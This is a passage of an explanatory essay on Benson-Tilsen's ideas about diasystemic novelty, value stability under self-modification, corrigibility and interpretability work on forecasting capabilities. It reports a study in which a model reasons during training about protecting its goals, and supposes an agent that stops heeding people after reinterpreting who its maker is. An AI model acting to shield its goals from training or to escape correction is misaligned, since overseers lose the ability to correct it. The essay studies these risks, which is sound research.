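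The March essay compares a growing mind to Neurath's ship. The philosopher Otto Neurath likened people revising their knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. An observer's correct account of how the mind works and what effects it will have may become wrong if the mind replaces some of the parts that the account describes.

A less obvious difficulty involves gemini modeling, Benson-Tilsen's term, from the Latin for "twins", for the way people often understand someone else's thought by running their own version of it. To guess what a friend will do on finding the front door locked, a person can imagine being at the door, without needing a theory of how the friend's mind works. The person needs a counterpart of the friend's thought and a similar enough context for it, including similar beliefs about where the spare key is. If the context in the friend's mind changes, the two versions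 will lead to different conclusions, even though the thought itself has stayed the same.

Benson-Tilsen illustrates this with computer code whose behaviour changes when a function it calls changes. Suppose a shop's invoicing code adds tax by calling a function that returns the rate. A programmer who knows that the rate is 20% will correctly predict a bill of £120 for goods worth £100. If a colleague changes the function to return 25%, the bill will be £125, even though the invoicing code hasn't changed. The implications of code also depend on what calls it. If a total was previously only displayed as an estimate, and another program starts using it to charge customers' cards, an old rounding error in the total will start to cost people money.

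He gives a similar example about goals. An agent can keep its goal but behave very differently after adopting a different decision theory, or method of choosing between actions. For example, an agent that wants as much money as possible might play a game against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both get more if neither betrays than if both do. The agent will betray its copy if it considers only what its own choice will cause, but will cooperate if it expects the copy to make the same choice.

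Diasystemic novelty disrupts gemini modeling the most because it alters the context of many elements at once. As in the vector analogy, each shift may be too small to notice, so an observer could keep trusting a model that was slightly wrong about every element. Benson-Tilsen adds that new structure often starts out inexplicit even for the mind that has it, so observers may not know what they have missed. If set theorists invented a powerful new way of thinking, outsiders who already couldn't follow their conversation would not notice.

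The March essay also describes ways to predict a mind's effects without following its thoughts. Someone who knows that Garry Kasparov is playing an amateur can expect him to win without being able to predict his moves. An observer who somehow knew that an agent had only one ultimate goal could draw conclusions about its effects, however much the agent learned. If a search can end only in a unique answer that others can verify, they can ignore how the search was done.

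Mathematical proof comes close to this last case. For the invariant subspace problem, Anthropic published a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof and ran it through three separate checkers, all of which accepted it. None of this required knowing how Claude had found the operator. The auditors did have to confirm that the formal statement was the right one, for example that it concerned Hilbert spaces and not the broader class of Banach spaces, where mathematicians had already found counterexamples in the 1980s. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since written an explanation of the construction for human readers, so the result need not stay ectosystemic for people.

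Few of the tasks people might give a powerful AI have a formal specification to check the result against. A plan for reorganising a hospital could meet every requirement its managers wrote down and still cause harm they had not thought to rule out. For such tasks, observers would need to know something about the mind that made the plan, and that knowledge would have to stay true as the mind changes.

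### What persists under pressure

Benson-Tilsen's June 2024 statement is about what could stay true of a mind as it changes. A feature of a mind is reflectively stable if it persists when the mind examines and modifies itself. Benson-Tilsen thinks other researchers have misunderstood this property. He says they associate it with guarantees or with theories of ideal agency, whereas his argument is more basic.

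1. A highly capable mind has a source of knowledge.
2. That source involves deep change.
3. A lot of deep change means that strong forces, namely the pursuit of goals, are acting on everything in the mind.
4. When such forces act on everything, nothing stays in place unless it has to. This applies to properties, architectures, constraints, data formats and conceptual schemes alike.
5. Anyone who wants something to stay in place, such as the property that the machine doesn't kill all humans, must therefore know what kinds of things can do so and in what contexts. Most things can't, so this takes specific knowledge.
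6. Some of the elements that stay also help determine which goals the mind pursues. The way they do this must itself keep them in place.

Benson-Tilsen adds that there are exceptions and possible escape routes, but he does not list them.

The conclusion depends most on steps 2, 3 and 4. The January essays give some support for step 2, but the statement contains no argument for steps 3 and 4. The conclusion doesn't depend on people's reasons for wanting AI, though those reasons help explain why anyone would build such a mind. These steps also don't depend on whether observers can understand the mind, since a property can disappear even if no one is watching.

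The alignment researcher Thomas Kwa replied that he found the argument too unclear to analyse, especially steps 2 and 3. His complaint is hard to dismiss for step 3. In the March essay, Benson-Tilsen gives reasons why a mind that gains a lot of novelty would pursue goals, chiefly that it would have to investigate unfamiliar things on its own initiative. But he qualifies them there with "might" and "maybe", while in June 2024 he writes "implies". Even a mind with strong goals might not direct them at how it works. In the March essay he claims only that strong pressures arise to the extent that a mind uses its capabilities to modify itself, and step 3 omits this condition.

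Another commenter, Lorxus, asked him to expand on step 2. He gave the example of a program that weighs its hypotheses by Bayesian reasoning. Its beliefs change all the time, but the rule for revising them stays the same and may even be reflectively stable. He thinks this does not solve the problem, because changes in belief are not deep. Deep change affects the elements that an observer would have called fundamental, as explained in his 2023 classification, which he links to. If such a program grew into a capable mind, he expects that its actual hypotheses would no longer be the items stored under the label "hypotheses". An observer might still be able to describe the mind as Bayesian, but not by pointing to the code that was meant to make it so.

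Lorxus doubted that an extremely capable mind would find it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. Benson-Tilsen replied that he had no idea what happens in the limit, but he guessed that whatever determines the mind's ultimate effects becomes stable in some important sense. His main claim was that the parts people now regard as the core architecture would be overturned, probably quite soon.

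A property's chance of surviving many major changes to a mind can depend heavily on whether the risk from each change falls over time. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose nothing protects the property and each change has an independent 1% chance of destroying it. Its chance of surviving 500 changes is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves with each change, the property has about a 98% chance of surviving however many changes follow. Benson-Tilsen's guess about the limit is compatible with a risk that eventually falls. But if the mind stabilizes only after overturning the parts its designers worked on, that stability will come too late to preserve what they put there.

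Jan Kulveit, who also works on alignment, brought up hierarchical agency, the study of agents made up of smaller agents. Benson-Tilsen's first impression was that this avoids the problem, and he compared it to explaining how a car moves by treating each wheel as a smaller car. Kulveit answered that minds face widespread pressure to divide into specialised parts, because connections use up resources and making a single mind larger usually brings diminishing returns. Living things became multicellular instead of growing ever larger cells, and programmers split software into packages. If Kulveit is right, the claim in step 3 that the forces act on everything may be too strong, since a change in one part would often stop at its boundary. But the boundaries would have to last, and they are as much a part of the architecture as anything else.

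Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, largely agreed with the statement. He thought most people working on the alignment of current systems were ignoring the problem, and he expected AGI to reflect on itself and to learn continuously. Learning could change its goals in a different way from reflection, for example if the AI concluded that what people mean by "human" also covers some artificial minds. Herd thought that keeping humans in charge of how the AI updates its goals and beliefs was a viable way past the problem, and he wanted researchers to say more explicitly that they were relying on this.

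Under Herd's proposal, a property could persist because people kept restoring it, even if nothing inside the mind protected it. They would need to recognise when an update had damaged the property, which depends heavily on keeping their understanding of the mind current. The AI would also have to keep accepting their corrections after it became capable of resisting them. Step 4 applies to this willingness as it does to any other feature of the mind.

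## What could keep values in place, and whether deep change can be detected

In October 2022, three months before he published the four terms, Benson-Tilsen wrote an essay on whether a mind that gains new understanding must also gain new values. He uses "values" very broadly there, for the ways a mind controls itself and the world, and "agency" for the capacity to organise action around goals. He concludes that an agent that learns a lot must accept either a lot of value drift, meaning change in what it pursues, or a lot of conflict. In his account, fully integrating new understanding shifts the agent's values, while understanding left almost wholly unintegrated comes with agency of its own, which conflicts with the agent.

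### Integration or conflict

The argument for value drift is that an agent can prefer one possible world to another only if it can describe both. New concepts change the worlds it can describe, and they may leave it unclear how its old preferences apply, as the fifth location did for de Blanc's agent in the corridor. Benson-Tilsen admits that this may not amount to a change of values, and everyday examples support both views. In an online discussion, one commenter noted that physics students don't usually change their tastes in art after a course on quantum mechanics. Another replied that changing their minds about whether God exists can certainly change people's goals.

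The argument for conflict starts from Benson-Tilsen's view that using an idea requires agency, because something has to connect the idea to others and work out how it applies in new situations. When understanding arrives faster than an agent can absorb it, some other agency has to do this work. For example, someone who can't solve a hard problem might run a program that searches for a solution. He argues that the harder the problem, the more likely the search is to find something that can keep gaining understanding by itself, and that such a thing would have goals. Its answers would also be hard to check. A person could test its account of electrical circuits by deriving Kirchhoff's laws independently, but that takes much of the effort they had hoped to save.

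The dilemma is less convincing for small pieces of understanding than for understanding that keeps developing. For example, a charting library is only loosely tied to the program that uses it, yet it has no goals that could conflict with the programmer's.

One solution Benson-Tilsen considers is for the agent to leave its old concepts in charge and act on new understanding only when the predicted consequences have a clear meaning in those concepts. A plan to warm a room would often pass, since temperature is the kind of natural latent variable that two very different models can share. But suppose the agent's old concepts don't include microbes, and it learns that a drug will cure a fever but also make resistant bacteria more common. Only the first consequence has a clear meaning in its old concepts. If the rule requires every consequence to have one, the agent can't use the drug, and it will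 have to forgo much of what new understanding offers. If the rule requires this of only some consequences, the agent may use the drug and ignore a danger its old concepts can't express. Someone could translate the danger as "later fevers will be harder to cure", but finding that translation takes some knowledge of microbes.

Benson-Tilsen tentatively concludes that integrated understanding is desirable and that human values must somehow be compatible with it. Alignment would then be mainly about integration, not mechanism design (setting rules and incentives so that parties with different goals produce a good result). He therefore prefers to risk value drift, so he needs values that can survive integration.

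### Values that run through the mind

Three years later, in *Ah Motiva 2* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025), he asked whether values are essentially diasystemic, meaning that a value consists of aspects of many other elements rather than being a separate element. He firmly asserts this only of human values as they are now.

His first example is friendship. Caring about a friend includes noticing them in the street more readily than one would an acquaintance, and having skills and activities that work better with them there. These elements support each other, so a weakened friendship can recover when one element brings the friend back to mind. If someone lost every memory, habit and expectation connected with the friend, a feeling of warmth might remain, but it would probably fade because it would have nothing to act through.

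Benson-Tilsen grants that a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values separate from its abilities. People already do this a little, for example when they write down that someone is a good friend and later trust the note. But he doubts that the separation could be complete, because a value has to refer to something. When he picks up some blueberries, his liking for them involves the circuits that control his hands and a visual system that has learned to spot blueberries quickly. He argues that these do more than carry out a preference stored deeper in the brain, because he can't like blueberries without knowing what they are, and he knows what they are by interacting with them. Different hands would work just as well, but he needs some way to interact with blueberries.

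If he is right about human values, designers can't copy a value by finding the part of the brain that holds it. They would also have trouble protecting such a value in an AI system by locking one part of the system in place, since changes elsewhere could alter what that part refers to.

His next example, valuing parliamentary government, doesn't fit the proposal that all values are diasystemic. People with this value want a parliament to settle public questions, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Benson-Tilsen compares it to a table that touches the many things resting on it and stops them falling, but doesn't change their structure, so the value isn't diasystemic.

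Such a value can still fail if it can't take in novelty. Suppose a new technology gives power to people whom the parliament can't control because it doesn't understand what they are doing. The parliament may deal competently with everything brought before it and still lose its authority. The new technology might also be a way of thinking, with no factories or weapons to regulate. Banning it would require what Benson-Tilsen calls the "Understanding Police", who would have to learn the forbidden way of thinking themselves in order to recognise it in disguise.

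He concludes that a lasting value of this kind must be "radically open", meaning open to new ways of thinking as well as to new objects. He calls radically open elements transsystemic, because they point from within a mind's present system to what lies beyond it. Curiosity is another example. Someone curious about ants already has a concept of ants, and their curiosity leads them to learn things that may change it.

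### An agent that treats itself as a flawed attempt

A corrigible agent cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Benson-Tilsen had already written in *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* that a mind must stay correctable while its elements change. In the 2025 essay, he describes corrigibility as a way for an agent to interpret itself. After working out a plan that it expects to have good results, the agent considers where the plan and its idea of a good result came from. Its makers were trying to build something that would act well on their behalf, and they may have made mistakes. The plan might seem good because it is good or because of those mistakes. The agent therefore treats its goals as stand-ins for a larger goal that it doesn't fully know.

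An agent that searches widely would need this caution because most of the plans it approves could be bad. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 plans it considers is good, and that its flawed judgement approves every good plan and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 100 plans, it would approve about six, and only one of those would be good. An agent that trusted its judgement would carry out the plan it liked best, while a corrigible agent would know that its approval was weak evidence and let its makers examine the plan.

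Benson-Tilsen calls this kind of value "self-interpretive" and expects it to produce diasystemic novelty, because an agent that reinterprets itself puts many existing elements to new uses. His example is a person who decides that God gave them a voice so that they could sing. The voice stays the same but has a new purpose, and the person may then find new purposes for other abilities.

The example also shows why the account is closer to a requirement that any solution must meet than to a solution itself. A person could interpret the same voice as meant for preaching or for calling for help. Benson-Tilsen lists other self-interpretive values, including one that leads an agent to identify with everyone who reasons as it does. Self-interpretation alone doesn't determine which of these an agent will adopt. The corrigible version also relies on the concepts of "makers", "mistake" and "correction"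 keeping their meaning as the agent's ontology changes. An agent that came to regard an earlier version of itself as its real maker could follow the same reasoning and stop listening to people.

The parliament argument has a similar limit, because it gives a reason why a closed value would lose control, but an open one can also disappear. A parliament that understood a new way of thinking perfectly might be persuaded by it and vote to abolish itself. Benson-Tilsen does not explain how to train or build a transsystemic value, or how to tell whether an AI system has one. The sixth step of his June 2024 statement is that whatever sets a mind's goals must do so in a way that keeps itself in place, and no known design yet meets this requirement.

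There is some evidence that an AI system can try to protect its goals while training changes it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report for the testing organisation Apollo Research that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape later models. It apparently does this to protect goals that it takes to be its developers' own. The finding does not cover protecting a goal when the concepts that express it change.

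### A proposed test for diasystemic change

Anyone who wants to correct a mind in time has to notice when it is changing. In a 2024 online discussion of the skills that AI safety teams need, Benson-Tilsen and several commenters debated whether interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, could help. A commenter named Bloom thought the field had room for work closer to the hard part of the problem. Benson-Tilsen called existing attempts to identify a model's ontology "pretty useless" because researchers look for things they already recognise. He said these attempts don't handle diasystemic novelty, or even try to avoid the problem of conceptual Doppelgängers. A Doppelgänger is a second version of some understanding, hidden inside another element that uses it, so an observer who finds and removes the first version hasn't removed the understanding.

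Another commenter replied that the field was moving towards these problems. The commenter thought researchers who follow a model through training would run into diasystemic novelty, especially if they focused on phase changes, when a model's structure or abilities change abruptly. Benson-Tilsen agreed this made sense and asked for results, but added that a field isn't addressing a problem just because it might do so later. The commenter knew of no clear progress but thought the direction was right.

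He also objected that language models are not minds. This makes his position hard to test, since he can set aside any result about language models. Even with a real mind, he expected interpretability to make some easy progress and then stall, at the latest when the mind invented ways of thinking new to humanity. When a commenter asked how he would check his own theories against reality, he said he would look at and think about human minds, and that introspection gives the best access to them. The commenter considered introspection very unreliable.

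The same commenter tried to turn the classification into a prediction about language models, using its example of refactoring. Researchers would train a model on simple tasks, such as finding syntax errors, in both functional and object-oriented code, and then on a harder task, such as writing documentation, in object-oriented code only. If the change of style was a real ontological shift, the model should fail to document functional code. The commenter expected this version to be wrong in some way, and Benson-Tilsen rejected it. The experiment tests whether a model can carry a skill from one kind of code to another, whereas his complaint was that observers can't detect diasystemic novelty in a mind.

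He suggested a different study, of a mind that has no explicit understanding of Bayesian reasoning but spends its time on activities that reward such reasoning, such as gambling games and predicting simple physical systems. An observer who sees only some of the mind's internals, or sees them only some of the time, would try to notice Bayesian reasoning growing implicitly in many places, and so predict that the mind will soon have it explicitly. Benson-Tilsen called this "easy mode" if the observer already understands Bayesian reasoning. He didn't particularly recommend the study, since he favours theory.

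A calculation with invented numbers shows how much that prior understanding helps. Suppose a change shifts 10,000 elements by 0.01 each, and every measurement has an independent random error of about 0.1. The shift in any one element is a tenth of the error and will go unnoticed. An observer who knows which way each element should move can reverse the sign of the measurements expected to fall, then average them all. The error of the average is 0.1/√10,000, or 0.001, so the shift is easy to detect. With access to only 100 elements, the error would be 0.01, as large as the shift itself. An observer who doesn't know the pattern can't tell which signs to reverse, and in a plain average the upward and downward shifts would cancel out. Adding up the squares of the measured changes avoids the cancelling, but here the shift would raise the total by less than the total's random variation.

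The 2024 discussion is the most substantial use of this vocabulary by anyone other than Benson-Tilsen, and its commenters took up only "diasystemic". Nearly four years after *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty*, the four terms have spread very little beyond Benson-Tilsen's essays. Interpretability researchers who study related changes write about emergence, phase transitions and precursors instead.

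### Forecasting an ability from inside a model

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) still presents predicting new abilities as a hope. Researchers could prepare for certain abilities if they could find the levels of training loss (a measure of a model's prediction error) at which those abilities tend to appear. One obstacle is chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the same ability can appear at different points in training, and that some smaller models never learn to continue a repeated sequence, depending on the random seed that sets their starting parameters.

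Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) comes closest to the kind of prediction Benson-Tilsen described. It studies induction, a model's ability to predict B after A because B followed A earlier in the text. Before a model can do this, it normally develops a simpler circuit called a previous-token head, which lets each position in the text draw on the one before it. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds, and they acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. They did so in almost the same order as they formed the simpler circuit (rank correlation 0.977). Tracking that circuit gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the run. The best rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

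Howe then fixed a forecasting rule before testing it on new models. The predicted interval contained the true time for all ten models in one new configuration, and for nine of ten trained on a new artificial language. Halving the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, more than doubled the delay between the circuit and the ability. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one, which forecasts that induction will arrive between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the forecast is steps 5,550 to 6,800. The new rule predicted correctly for all five models in a further blind test.

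One of Howe's tests, designed to make the method fail, is the most instructive for Benson-Tilsen's proposal. Howe trained ten models on an artificial language in which knowing the previous token (a small unit of text) helps even without induction, and prevented induction from forming. The simpler circuit, which tracks the previous token, set off a false alarm in all ten. The false alarms disappeared when the method also required early signs of copying behaviour. Someone watching for the ingredients of Bayesian reasoning would face the same difficulty, because a mind might develop them for other purposes and never combine them.

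Howe's forecasts are still an easier task than Benson-Tilsen's easy mode, because they involve tracking one known circuit towards one known ability with full access to the model, whereas diasystemic novelty would involve small changes in many places. Howe also acknowledges that most worrying abilities have no known precursor.

A broader measure is much less precise. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, measured roughly how many independent dimensions a model's internal activity uses on each task. Billa trained models of six sizes on eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication. The number of dimensions fell sharply early in training and then recovered. On hard tasks, accuracy rose only afterwards. In a public language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the fall and recovery came about 49,000 training steps before the model could do a logical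 deduction task.

That lead is less useful than it looks. The low point on the deduction task came at step 32, about as early as on the other tasks Billa tested on such models, so the gap is long mainly because the model learned deduction late. A version with 410 million parameters showed the same fall and recovery, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%, so by Howe's standards this was a false alarm. Billa also notes that the measure can show that reorganisation is happening but not what kind of circuit is forming.

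Billa's other experiment is closer to detecting implicit understanding. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activity. Just before the smallest model learned to copy five tokens, it got almost no answers right, yet a probe could identify the correct token 81% of the time. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the model had to get all five tokens right, and five independent guesses at 81% would all be correct about 35% of the time. That is still far above the model's score, although a probe can learn part of a task itself. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) likewise separates what a model can do from what is accessible inside it. It also warns that an internal measurement over time can be impossible to interpret if researchers choose which cases to measure based on the behaviour they want to explain.

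Other researchers have looked for Bayesian reasoning itself. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) uses artificial problems that are too numerous for a model to memorise and have a known correct posterior, the probabilities a perfect reasoner would assign after seeing the evidence. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) looks for the same geometric structures in full-sized language models. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), models represent each learned task as a direction in their internal activity. As they read more of a sequence, they mix these directions in proportions that closely follow each task's posterior probability.

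These results suggest that observers can recognise Bayesian inference inside a model when they know the correct answer and what to look for. Benson-Tilsen's study would also require them to follow that inference through training and across unrelated activities, and to predict when the model could state the principle or deliberately apply it somewhere new. Howe's blocked models suggest a useful control, a mind that gambles and predicts physical systems but never has a reason to connect the two.
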